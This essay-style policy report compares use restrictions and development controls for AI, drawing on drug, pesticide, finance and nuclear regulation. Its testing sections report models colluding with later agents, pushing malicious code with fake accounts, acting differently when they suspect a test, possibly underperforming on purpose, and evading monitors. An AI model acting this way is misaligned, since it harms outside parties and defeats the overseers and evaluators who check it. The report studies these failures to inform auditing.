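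National figures do not clearly show an improvement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reports a study that found that 0.65% of women became pregnant in 2006 and 0.33% in 2009, compared with an earlier estimate of 0.29% under SMART. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) gives a rate of about 0.1% of patients between 2017 and 2021. The fall since 2009 may be partly real, but some patients may not report a pregnancy to the programme, and pregnancies also declined among American teenagers as a whole.

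The FDA concluded that iPLEDGE was meeting its goal, partly because pregnancy tests detected 20 to 48 pregnancies in each reporting period before the patient took the drug. In the same periods, however, 169 to 182 pregnancies were exposed to it. Most of these women had conceived during treatment, and the usual explanations were failed contraception, failed abstinence or not using two forms of contraception. The programme can stop a pharmacist from dispensing the drug, but it can't observe what patients do at home. In each period, between one and eight of the pregnancies involved pills left over from an earlier prescription. Abroms and colleagues also warned that people could buy the drug online without joining the programme.

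Stricter conditions also delay treatment. Between 15% and 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the seven-day deadline for their first isotretinoin prescription and had to wait 19 days from their last pregnancy test before taking another. That wait led to the discovery of 12 pregnancies in about five years. In February 2026 the FDA approved removing the wait, according to a pharmacists' association notice, NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026). Doctors may also let patients test at home once treatment has begun. In 2023, FDA reviewers had recommended against home tests because some patients had falsified the results. The agency has accepted some loss of control in return for fewer delays.

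### Limits on retail trading

In a binary option, a client bets on whether a price will be above a certain level at a certain time. If a correct €100 bet wins €80, a wrong one loses the full €100 and the chances are even, the client loses €10 per bet on average. A contract for difference (CFD) pays the client the change in the price of an asset, such as a currency or share, which the client does not have to own. Brokers let clients take positions much larger than their deposits, which is called leverage.

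In March 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) reported national regulators' finding that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money on contracts for difference (CFDs), with average losses of €1,600 to €29,000 per client (ESMA, 2018). ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail clients from 2 July 2018. A month later it capped leverage on CFDs at levels ranging from 30:1 for major currencies to 2:1 for cryptocurrencies (ESMA, 2018). Brokers also had to close a client's positions when the money in the account fell to half of the minimum deposit, and clients could no longer lose more than they had in the account.

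The leverage limit strongly affects how quickly a client can lose money. At 30:1, a deposit of €1,000 supports a position of €30,000. A 1.7% fall in the price costs the client €500, and the broker must then close the position. At 2:1, the position is worth €2,000, and the price has to fall by 25% before the client loses the same amount. But the rule doesn't make the client better at choosing investments, and someone who keeps making bad trades can still lose everything in the account.

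The figures on losses predate the restrictions, so they are a reason to act but not evidence that the restrictions worked. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority estimated in 2019 that permanent limits on contracts for difference (CFDs) would save retail clients £267 million to £451 million a year, but that forecast isn't evidence that the limits worked either.

Clients and firms also had several ways around the rules. DLA Piper (2018) describes concerns that firms outside the EU would continue to sell binary options to Europeans. ESMA's chairman, Steven Maijoor, replied that its powers also covered offers from abroad. They do in law, but they are much harder to enforce against a website whose owners have no office or assets in the EU than against a broker in Paris. Nobody can tell from European brokers' accounts how many clients moved abroad, so a fall in reported losses could partly reflect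 losses that moved with them.

Other clients could stay with a European broker and ask to be treated as professionals if they passed two of three tests of wealth, trading activity and work experience. The British regulator also saw a risk that firms would offer similar bets under another name. It extended its ban to binary options packaged as tradable securities, which ESMA had left out, and applied its leverage limits to options that work much like CFDs.

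### What makes a restriction enforceable

A restriction is easiest to enforce when officials can observe a seller or user and nobody can easily use the product for something else. Officials could observe the sale of methyl parathion but could not control what the buyer did next. Regulators could inspect European CFD brokers, but clients could open accounts elsewhere. Even perfect enforcement will achieve little if the permitted use is itself harmful, as with dicamba.

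The CV tool from the earlier example meets both conditions fairly well. Employers that use it are easy to identify, and a program that scores job applicants has few other uses. By contrast, people can use a frontier model for almost anything. But while the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can see each request and block a user within minutes. The manufacturer of methyl parathion had no comparable control over a container it had already sold.

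### Prohibited uses in the EU

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is mostly a list of purposes for which nobody may sell or use AI. Since 2 February 2025 it has prohibited eight practices, some with exceptions:

- manipulating people with hidden or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm;
- scoring people's social behaviour and treating them badly in an unrelated setting or to an unjustified degree;
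- predicting whether someone will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality;
- building facial recognition databases by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data, such as faces, to infer traits like race, religion or sexual orientation;
- identifying people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement.

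Two more bans took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they cover AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

These rules mainly protect individuals from abuse and unfair treatment. None of them specifically bans using AI to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Other laws make such acts crimes, and the AI Act addresses the underlying danger by imposing duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models.

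The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. National authorities do much of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but according to AKOS it does not supervise those used by the police, border authorities or courts. A national authority may therefore have to act against its own country's police to enforce the limits on facial recognition.

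An older case shows how hard it can be to enforce such a ban against a foreign company. In September 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of faces from the internet, €30.5 million under privacy law. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU privacy rules did not apply to it. Article 5 now bans building databases this way and carries a larger maximum fine, but authorities may still be unable to collect it.

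The new rules on intimate images in effect require developers of general-purpose tools to build in safeguards. According to Lewis Silkin, a law firm, a provider breaks the ban if making such images is the system's intended purpose. A provider can also break it if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and correct reported misuse. An app that advertises "undressing" people in photographs clearly meets the first condition. The developer of an ordinary image editor can comply by testing for this misuse, blocking it and responding to complaints.

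### Limits on who may use a capable model

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public because it could hack into computer systems. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. This was a voluntary limit on who could use the model, similar in form to reserving a pesticide for certified applicators.

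In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Other developers' models would reach the same level by about November if they followed the trend. Restricting access is therefore most useful for giving defenders time, and it will achieve little if they don't use that time to fix their software.

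#### The federal actions of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy, in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order instructed national security agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. Developers could then ask the government whether an unreleased model was capable enough to fall under a new framework, in which they could give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement.

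A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its more restricted Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Such a rule is hard to apply to an online service because the company usually doesn't know its customers' nationality, so to exclude every foreigner immediately it may have to exclude Americans too. Access returned on 1 July.

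The government also influenced OpenAI's next release. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

#### Whether this is licensing

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) called the result licensing in practice. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) had reached the same conclusion in June. This is not licensing in the strict sense, because the order does not make it illegal to release a model without approval. But a developer that has seen a competitor lose its product for 19 days has a strong reason to wait for the government's agreement, so for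 that developer a voluntary review differs little from a licence.

Under a normal licensing system, companies would at least know what they have to prove, how long a decision will take and how to appeal. The government reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release details. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the policy as a series of interventions in individual companies, made without clear rules.

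The government has good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knows the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the answers might help hackers. But the government could publish deadlines, a way to appeal and the number of models it has delayed without revealing any questions.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out political motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic for trying to limit the military use of its models. The suspicion may be wrong, but published criteria would make it easier to check. The article also notes that Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, which a company can reasonably do while objecting to how officials use that power.

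### Whether to regulate uses or development

*Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, June 2026), a paper from Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders but have little prospect of controlling its development worldwide. Steven Koonin, a former senior official in the US Department of Energy, gives three reasons. First, inspectors can detect a uranium enrichment plant, but AI training looks like other computing and developers can copy a finished model in seconds. Second, countries tend to break agreements that put them at a military or economic disadvantage. Third, voters would not support limits on AI development for long because AI has so many benefits, including in medicine and farming.

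These objections are strong against a worldwide treaty but weaker against a national law. The United States can require American companies to protect a dangerous model from theft without controlling every developer in the world. Koonin replies that a company could move abroad or publish its model if it found domestic supervision intolerable. The events of June 2026 show that Washington can at least make a leading company withdraw a product quickly, but not whether companies would stay under a demanding law for many years.

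Koonin's example of undetectable training is also less relevant to frontier models than it seems. It concerns a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens of data, training would take about

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

That is about one-sixteenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Training a model above that threshold takes much more computing power, usually in large data centres that are harder to hide. But as algorithms become more efficient, controls on the largest training runs may only delay the spread of a dangerous ability.

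In practice, the disagreement is smaller than the paper's title suggests. Koonin opposes compulsory approval before release but wants American developers to record their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to those records. These duties would apply to developers regardless of what their customers do. Koonin also supports narrow international agreements on uses with few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems.

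#### A general-purpose model

Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, a security engineer uses it to find flaws in a company's network, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. A hiring rule works well for the employer, because officials can find and inspect employers. The rule can require the employer to test the model and give rejected applicants an explanation, without affecting the engineer.

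A ban on attacking hospitals is less useful against a criminal, who is already breaking the law. The developer is often the only one who can stop the attack before it happens, but a criminal's requests may look much like an engineer's. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives ten million requests a day and 100 come from attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of the attackers' requests and 0.1% of the others would stop 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked request in 100 would come from an attacker.

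Checking users can work better than judging each request. The developer could give a security engineer full access after verifying their employer, and give everyone else a version that refuses the most dangerous tasks. Project Glasswing used a strict form of this approach. An approved user could still misuse the model, as a certified pesticide applicator did by spraying houses, but the developer could keep records and withdraw access. Only the developer can enforce this use restriction, so a law that applied only to users would miss the developer's role, which is the most important part.

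#### Open weights

People who download an open model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can run it on their own computers, where the developer can't see their requests. They can also remove its safeguards, as the cheap fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo suggested. Recalling an open model is even less effective than recalling methyl parathion was, because people can copy the files indefinitely and nobody knows who has them.

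A developer can forbid some uses in the model's licence, but it will struggle to enforce the ban against users it can't identify or sue. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military uses, but in 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a Llama model for military intelligence work.

Use restrictions still protect people from many consumer harms. If an employer builds a CV-screening tool from an open model, regulators can inspect the employer just as they would if it had bought the tool from a vendor. It doesn't matter much that thousands of other people have the same model.

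Use restrictions are hard to rely on against catastrophic misuse of open models, because one person with a copy may be enough to cause a disaster and officials don't know whom to inspect. Koonin treats the spread of open models as evidence that governments can't control development, but it makes use even harder to control than development. The last good opportunity to restrict such a model is before its developer publishes it. A national rule can't stop a foreign developer from publishing a similar model, but it could delay widespread access.

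Governments can also restrict other things an attacker needs. Koonin recommends checking orders for synthetic DNA against a list of dangerous sequences. DNA suppliers are easier to find than people with a downloaded model, and the check works whichever model the customer used. But Koonin warns that AI could help people design new dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

#### Harm before release

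Some dangers arise before a developer has any customers. A spy could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could damage other computer systems during a test. If a company uses a new model internally for four months before selling it, a rule that applies only to customers would not cover those months and would come too late to prevent a theft in the first week.

The 30-day review in the June 2026 order has a similar weakness. If the company gave officials access 30 days before release, they would first examine the model after three months of internal use. They could recommend changes for the public version but could not undo a theft. New York's law covers this period better because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use.

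A government could also restrict how developers use models internally. For example, it could forbid a developer from letting an untested model change the company's security software without human approval. This would be a use restriction because it limits what the model may do, but it would apply to the developer during development. To enforce it, inspectors would need access to the company's internal records and systems, since there would be no sale or customer complaint to alert them.

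## What can be measured about frequent harms and about catastrophes

A regulator has to measure harm to find out whether a restriction or an audit has reduced it, and frequent harms are much easier to measure than catastrophes. The CV tool in the earlier example scores 200,000 applications a year and unfairly rejects one in a hundred. An auditor could draw 10,000 applications at random and ask experienced recruiters to reread them. If the recruiters found 100 unfair rejections, the true rate would probably lie between 0.8% and 1.2%, or 1,600 to 2,400 people a year. If the vendor then repaired the tool and a second sample contained only 50, chance would be very unlikely to explain the drop.

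The recruiters may share the tool's biases, and the employer never learns how well most rejected applicants would have done the job. The impact ratio avoids both problems by counting only whom the tool selects. Even an imperfect measure can show whether a rule is working if it is applied the same way each year.

Catastrophes provide no such series. If five frontier developers operated for ten years without one, the record would cover 50 developer-years and contain no events to count.

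### What a clean record proves

Suppose that every trial has the same unknown probability p of failure and that no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians take the largest believable p to be the one that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

This reverses the calculation behind the auditor's sample of invoices. The statistician James Hanley and a colleague published it for doctors in 1983 as the "rule of three", and the medical article *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to every practising surgeon.

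If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. At the same confidence level, the 50 developer-years without a catastrophe would show only that the risk is below 6% per developer per year. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take the same five developers 600 years without a catastrophe.

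The rule gives a rate per trial, and even a low rate can mean many failures when a model is heavily used. A model that receives ten million requests a day could fail ten times a day at a rate of one in a million. To show that it fails less than once a year, a tester would need about 11 billion trials without a failure. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 630.

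The result is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that a cautious limit can lead to bad decisions if people treat it as the actual rate. Suppose a surgeon has done 30 operations by a new method without a death, which puts the limit at 10%. If 5% of patients die under the old method, a surgeon who treats the limit as the actual rate will reject the new method, although nothing in the record suggests that it is worse.

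Winkler and colleagues would combine the count with what people already know. If earlier experience with similar products counts as 7,000 clean trials, another 3,000 bring the total to 10,000, and the limit falls to three in 10,000. This works for a new version of a familiar drug, but experts disagree about what is already known about a frontier model, so two auditors could reach very different figures from the same clean tests.

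The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* notes. AI tests often meet neither condition. If a tester asks 100 dangerous questions in 30 wordings each, and the model always responds the same way to every wording of a question, the 3,000 trials amount to 100 and the limit is 3%. The probability also varies, because attackers look for a weakness and then use it repeatedly. A flaw that affects one random request in a million may affect every request from someone who has found it.

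One test run can influence another. TechSpot reported that in a hacking exercise in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 left public messages and instructions for other AI agents taking the test, and that later agents found and followed them.

### Tests that a model recognises

Testers assess catastrophic risks with substitutes, such as a harmless microbe or a simulated network, because they cannot cause a real catastrophe. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real case.

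The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made its July exercise less artificial than it had intended by leaving internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in ten runs a model did something forbidden on the real internet, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

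The institute then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how often eight models would do something similar. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. If each scenario counts as one trial, the rule of three puts Opus 5.5's rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

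However, the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from this suspicion. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped.

Suppose that a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 3,000 clean trials, only 300 then provide evidence of how it behaves in real use, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about real use. Testers can't easily make this correction, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

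Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on records of both. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In every commercial family, the newest model did best.

Models that suspect they are being tested do not always behave better. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model suspected a test, considered that refusing might be the right answer, and carried out the dangerous instruction anyway. A model may also behave worse if it believes that nothing around it is real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but in 89%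 it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Tests can therefore either overstate or understate the danger.

Asking a model what it would do is no substitute for observing what it does. Järviniemi and colleagues added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person to Mythos 5's working notes. When they asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone and was outside its task. An auditor who relied on these answers would have passed the model, but when the researchers let it continue working, it attacked in every run they observed, even with 16 such additions.

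### Injury rates at Texas City

The oil company BP had good figures on frequent harms and treated them as evidence about the risk of catastrophe. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at its Texas City refinery overfilled a tower, and flammable liquid escaped, ignited and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180 (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, *Refinery Explosion and Fire*, 2007).

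At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) distinguished personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls that usually hurt one worker, from process safety, which concerns leaks, corrosion and other faults that can cause an explosion. BP had worked hard on personal safety, and it took its improved injury rates as a sign that its processes were safe too.

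Even if the injury figures were accurate, they would not support that conclusion, because workers can avoid everyday injuries such as falls on the stairs in a plant whose pipes are wearing thin. ISHN, a safety magazine, reported that consultants working for the panel found neglected thinning pipes and overdue equipment tests, and that BP had failed to learn from near misses at all five of its US refineries.

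BP collected some relevant data, but according to the panel it did not understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Senior managers received totals that obscured the figures for individual refineries. BP's audits mainly checked whether the legally required systems existed, rather than whether they kept the plants safe, and repeatedly found the same faults. The panel was asked to assess safety management and was not asked to determine the cause of the explosion, so it did not show that misreading the data caused it.

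The workplace safety regulator made a similar mistake. The Chemical Safety Board criticised it for concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast* (2007). CBS News' *Probe Of 2005 BP Blast Cites Lax Oversight* reports that the Texas City refinery had had several fatal accidents in 30 years but only one federal inspection of its process safety.

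The panel recommended that BP track process safety with its own indicators, including ones that can worsen before an accident, such as the number of overdue pipe inspections. For a frontier developer, the number of complaints about wrong answers would resemble the injury rate, because it could fall every year while protection against theft of the model got worse. An auditor can use figures on small harms as evidence about large ones only where both have the same causes.

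### Bank losses in the tail

Banks before 2008 had far more data than BP, and many used it to calculate "value at risk". In one common version, this is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in 100. With about 250 trading days a year, the bank can check whether its losses exceed the figure on two or three of them, as the model predicts. But the figure doesn't measure how large those losses will be. Two banks could each have a value at risk of $10 million, yet one might lose $12 million on its worst day and the other $2 billion.

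Di Francesco and colleagues cite an official British review that partly blamed the 2008 crisis on misplaced trust in complex models. The models had not properly allowed for extreme losses or for links between risks.

Links between loan defaults can make many defaults in one year far more likely. Suppose a bank holds 100 loans and each has a 1% chance of default in a year. If the defaults are independent, the chance of ten or more in one year is about one in 13 million. Now suppose that a slump comes one year in 20 and raises the chance of default to 10%, while in other years it is about 0.5%. The average is still about 1%, but the chance of ten or more defaults is now 2.7%, or about one year in 36. A bank with data from only ten good years would probably underestimate even the average.

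After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators relied much more on stress tests. In a stress test, regulators choose a severe scenario, such as a deep recession with a collapse in house prices, and calculate whether each bank would have enough capital left. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest American banks and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. A stress test doesn't require an estimate of how likely the scenario is, which makes it attractive when nobody can measure that.

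A stress test depends on someone choosing the right scenario. US unemployment averaged 9.3% in 2009, above the 8.9% that regulators had assumed for that year in the more severe case of their bank stress test. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European stress test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue by October. The test had measured its capital, but Dexia's immediate problem was that it could no longer borrow the short-term money it relied on.

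An auditor could stress-test a frontier developer in much the same way, by supposing that its filter for dangerous requests has failed, or that an employee is working for a foreign state, and examining what would still prevent a disaster. The auditor would learn how the developer would cope with those events but not how likely they are, and would learn nothing about events nobody thought to include.

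### Counting precursors

Disasters usually happen when several things go wrong at once, and some of those things happen often enough to be counted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has counted them since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it set up shortly after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

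Nuclear plants must report certain faults and incidents to the NRC. In 2024 they filed 165 reports, of which the agency's staff screened out 141 and analysed the other 24 as potential accident precursors (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The staff calculate each event's conditional core damage probability, which is how likely it was to lead to reactor core damage, given what was still working (NRC, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*).

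Suppose, with invented figures, that a storm cuts off a plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is under repair. If the second generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, and staff then fail to restore power in time once in ten, the conditional probability of both failures is 1/100 × 1/10, or one in 1,000. According to Reyes's *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the NRC counts an event as a precursor if its conditional probability is at least one in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. An older NRC report listed 138 precursors in a decade. The last significant one it recorded was in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found that acid had corroded a deep cavity in the reactor's lid.

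Adding up the conditional probabilities gives a rough estimate of the risk from all plants together. If the industry had ten precursors a year, each with a one in 10,000 chance of leading to core damage, it could expect about one damaged core in 1,000 years. Because the estimate is based on precursors, analysts can notice that it has doubled without waiting for cores to be damaged. The estimate is much less useful for a single plant, which may go years without a precursor.

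The method depends on complete reporting. The Baker panel thought BP's system probably led to underreporting of near misses, and a plant that underreports them will look safer than one that reports them all. An auditor therefore has to check how a firm finds incidents before drawing conclusions from a low count.

AI developers have begun to look for precursors of catastrophe in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A fourth case was in records that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. This search was thorough, but the company carried it out itself and used its own model to review the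 9.2 million records flagged in the first pass.

The bigger gap in the data concerns the second half of the calculation, the chance that the barriers fail. Engineers have decades of records on how often emergency generators fail to start, but no comparable records exist for the barriers between a misbehaving model and a catastrophe. An auditor can therefore count the incidents but has to guess how close each one came to catastrophe.

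### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began to require one for every offshore oil platform after an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. The operator must explain how a disaster could happen and what would prevent it. The argument can rest on how the system works, so it doesn't need a long record of past disasters.

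Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the developer's hardware lets at most one gigabyte an hour leave the data centre. Copying them out would take 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. If staff check the outgoing traffic every week, they have at least five chances to notice the theft. An auditor could test the limit in an afternoon, without knowing how often spies try to steal models. But the auditor can't be sure that the developer has thought of every way to steal the weights. An employee might carry out a disk, or a thief might find a way to compress the file.

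A safety case can also reduce the number of tests needed to estimate a low failure rate. Suppose a dangerous request succeeds only if it gets past both a filter and a separate monitor, and each stops all of 3,000 test requests. Each then has a failure rate below about one in 1,000. If they fail independently, both fail together less than about once in a million requests, and showing this took 6,000 trials instead of three million. But if one request in 10,000 defeats both, the real rate is at least 100 times higher, and 3,000 trials would probably not reveal it.

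AI safeguards may well fail together. Järviniemi and colleagues describe an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 wrongly reasoned that its actions were acceptable. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look justified. The same error would then have caused both the misbehaviour and the monitor's failure to catch it.

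Safety cases are also weakened if models can recognise when they are being tested. Li and colleagues note that such tests are the main evidence in AI developers' safety cases. An argument that a model is too weak to help with a weapon, for example, usually depends on tests in which the model did badly, and a model could do badly on purpose. UK AISI warns that its current tests might miss a sophisticated model that sabotages its user's work only when confident of success.

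The people who write a safety case may also start from the conclusion they want. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official inquiry found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because those preparing it assumed the aircraft was safe. An auditor should therefore try to work out independently how a disaster could happen before reading the developer's argument.

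Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would need to know the probability of catastrophe. None of these methods can measure that probability, but each could support a narrower finding. The figures in the table are invented.

| Method | A finding the auditor could defend | What the auditor would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Clean trials | The filter stopped 3,000 independent requests, so it probably misses fewer than one in 1,000 of that kind | How it handles other kinds of request, or how a model that recognised the test behaves in real use |
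| Rates of small harms | Complaints about false medical answers fell by a third | Whether dangers with other causes have grown |
| Stress test | If the filter failed completely, staff would notice within an hour | How likely the failure is, and what would happen in other scenarios |
| Precursor count | Models exceeded their permissions 12 times this year, compared with 20 last year | How many cases nobody found, and how close each came to disaster |
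| Safety case | At the present limit on outgoing data, copying the model would take about 42 days | Whether there is another way to steal it |

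## The argument that one instrument can serve both harms

Frequent harms and catastrophes need different methods of measurement, but a regulator might still collect information about both in the same way. For example, a state could require the CV tool's vendor and the frontier developer to file the same form with the same authority, keep the same kinds of records and report incidents through the same channel. The argument for doing this has four premises:

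1. Both aims need the same facts: who builds what, who is responsible for it and what has gone wrong.
2. The same internal controls, such as incident reporting, documentation and protection for whistleblowers, reduce both harms.
3. Small harms warn of large ones or accumulate into them.
4. One regime costs less than two and wins support from more people.

The first three premises are about whether a shared instrument would work, and the fourth is about whether it would be worth its cost and whether a legislature would pass it.

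### Whether both aims need the same facts

US financial regulators have tested the first premise since 2012 with Form PF, the confidential form on which investment advisers describe their hedge funds and other private funds. Congress called for these reports in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to help the SEC protect investors and to help the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, watch for risks to the whole financial system. These purposes roughly match consumer and catastrophic harm, because a fraud costs identifiable investors their money, while a chain of failing funds could damage the entire economy.

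SEC-registered advisers must file Form PF if they manage at least $150 million in private funds. Most report once a year on their funds' size, borrowing, strategy and types of investor, and some of the largest report more often and in more detail. According to the SEC's *Annual Staff Report Relating to the Use of Form PF Data* (2026), 4,002 advisers reported on 54,206 funds in the second quarter of 2025.

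#### Who used the data

SEC staff combine Form PF with the public Form ADV in automated reports that help inspectors prepare for visits and decide what to ask. They also look for hedge funds whose reported returns or holdings don't fit their strategy, and some of these checks have led to enforcement investigations. FSOC receives the Form PF data through the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a Treasury office that supports it. The Federal Reserve and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) also have access.

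FSOC is mainly concerned with dangers such as heavy borrowing by large funds. OFR data cited in *Large hedge funds push leverage to post-pandemic high* show that the ratio of assets to equity at the ten largest US hedge funds rose from 18.2 to 23.9 in three months. The fall in asset values needed to wipe out their equity therefore shrank from 5.5% to 4.2%.

The SEC used Form PF for both purposes from early on. In its first report on the form, the SEC (2013) said the form's primary aim was to supply FSOC with data, but it was already using the data for inspections and investigations. AIMA, the hedge fund industry's trade body, later conceded in *The SEC’s Form PF Data usage* that the SEC had proved wrong the critics who expected it to be overwhelmed by the form. AIMA also credited the form with helping to suppress systemic risk, but that is much harder to establish. The SEC's annual report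 describes how staff use the data but does not count the frauds they caught or the crises they averted.

#### What official reviews found

Official reviews found serious gaps in the information FSOC got from the form. Mark Flood and Phillip Monin simulated thousands of portfolios of shares and share options, choosing the weights so that every portfolio would produce the same answers to the form's questions about market risk. When they measured the risk in other ways, they found vast differences, according to the OFR (2016). A regulator with only the forms could not have told the safer portfolios from the riskier ones. Because the portfolios were simulated, the study doesn't show how many real funds look safer on the form than they are.

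Vague answers are a smaller problem for an inspector investigating fraud, who can visit the fund and ask for its records. FSOC has to judge the combined risk from thousands of funds and can't follow up with each one.

Good answers from individual funds would not be enough unless someone combined them. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2022) record that hedge funds' exposure to US government bonds grew by $960 billion in the two years before March 2020. About $700 billion of this probably came from one kind of trade, in which a fund buys bonds with borrowed money and sells futures contracts on them to profit from a small price gap. The gap widened when the pandemic hit. The funds lost money and had to provide more collateral, which may have forced some to sell bonds.

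The *Financial Stability Oversight Council Statement on Nonbank Financial Intermediation* (2022) concluded that hedge funds had materially contributed to the disruption of the bond market, though they were not its only cause. It also found that regulators still lacked some data on hedge funds, including on an important source of their borrowing. The Council had already said in 2016, in a document published by the U.S. Treasury Department, that no single regulator had all the information needed to evaluate hedge funds' risks.

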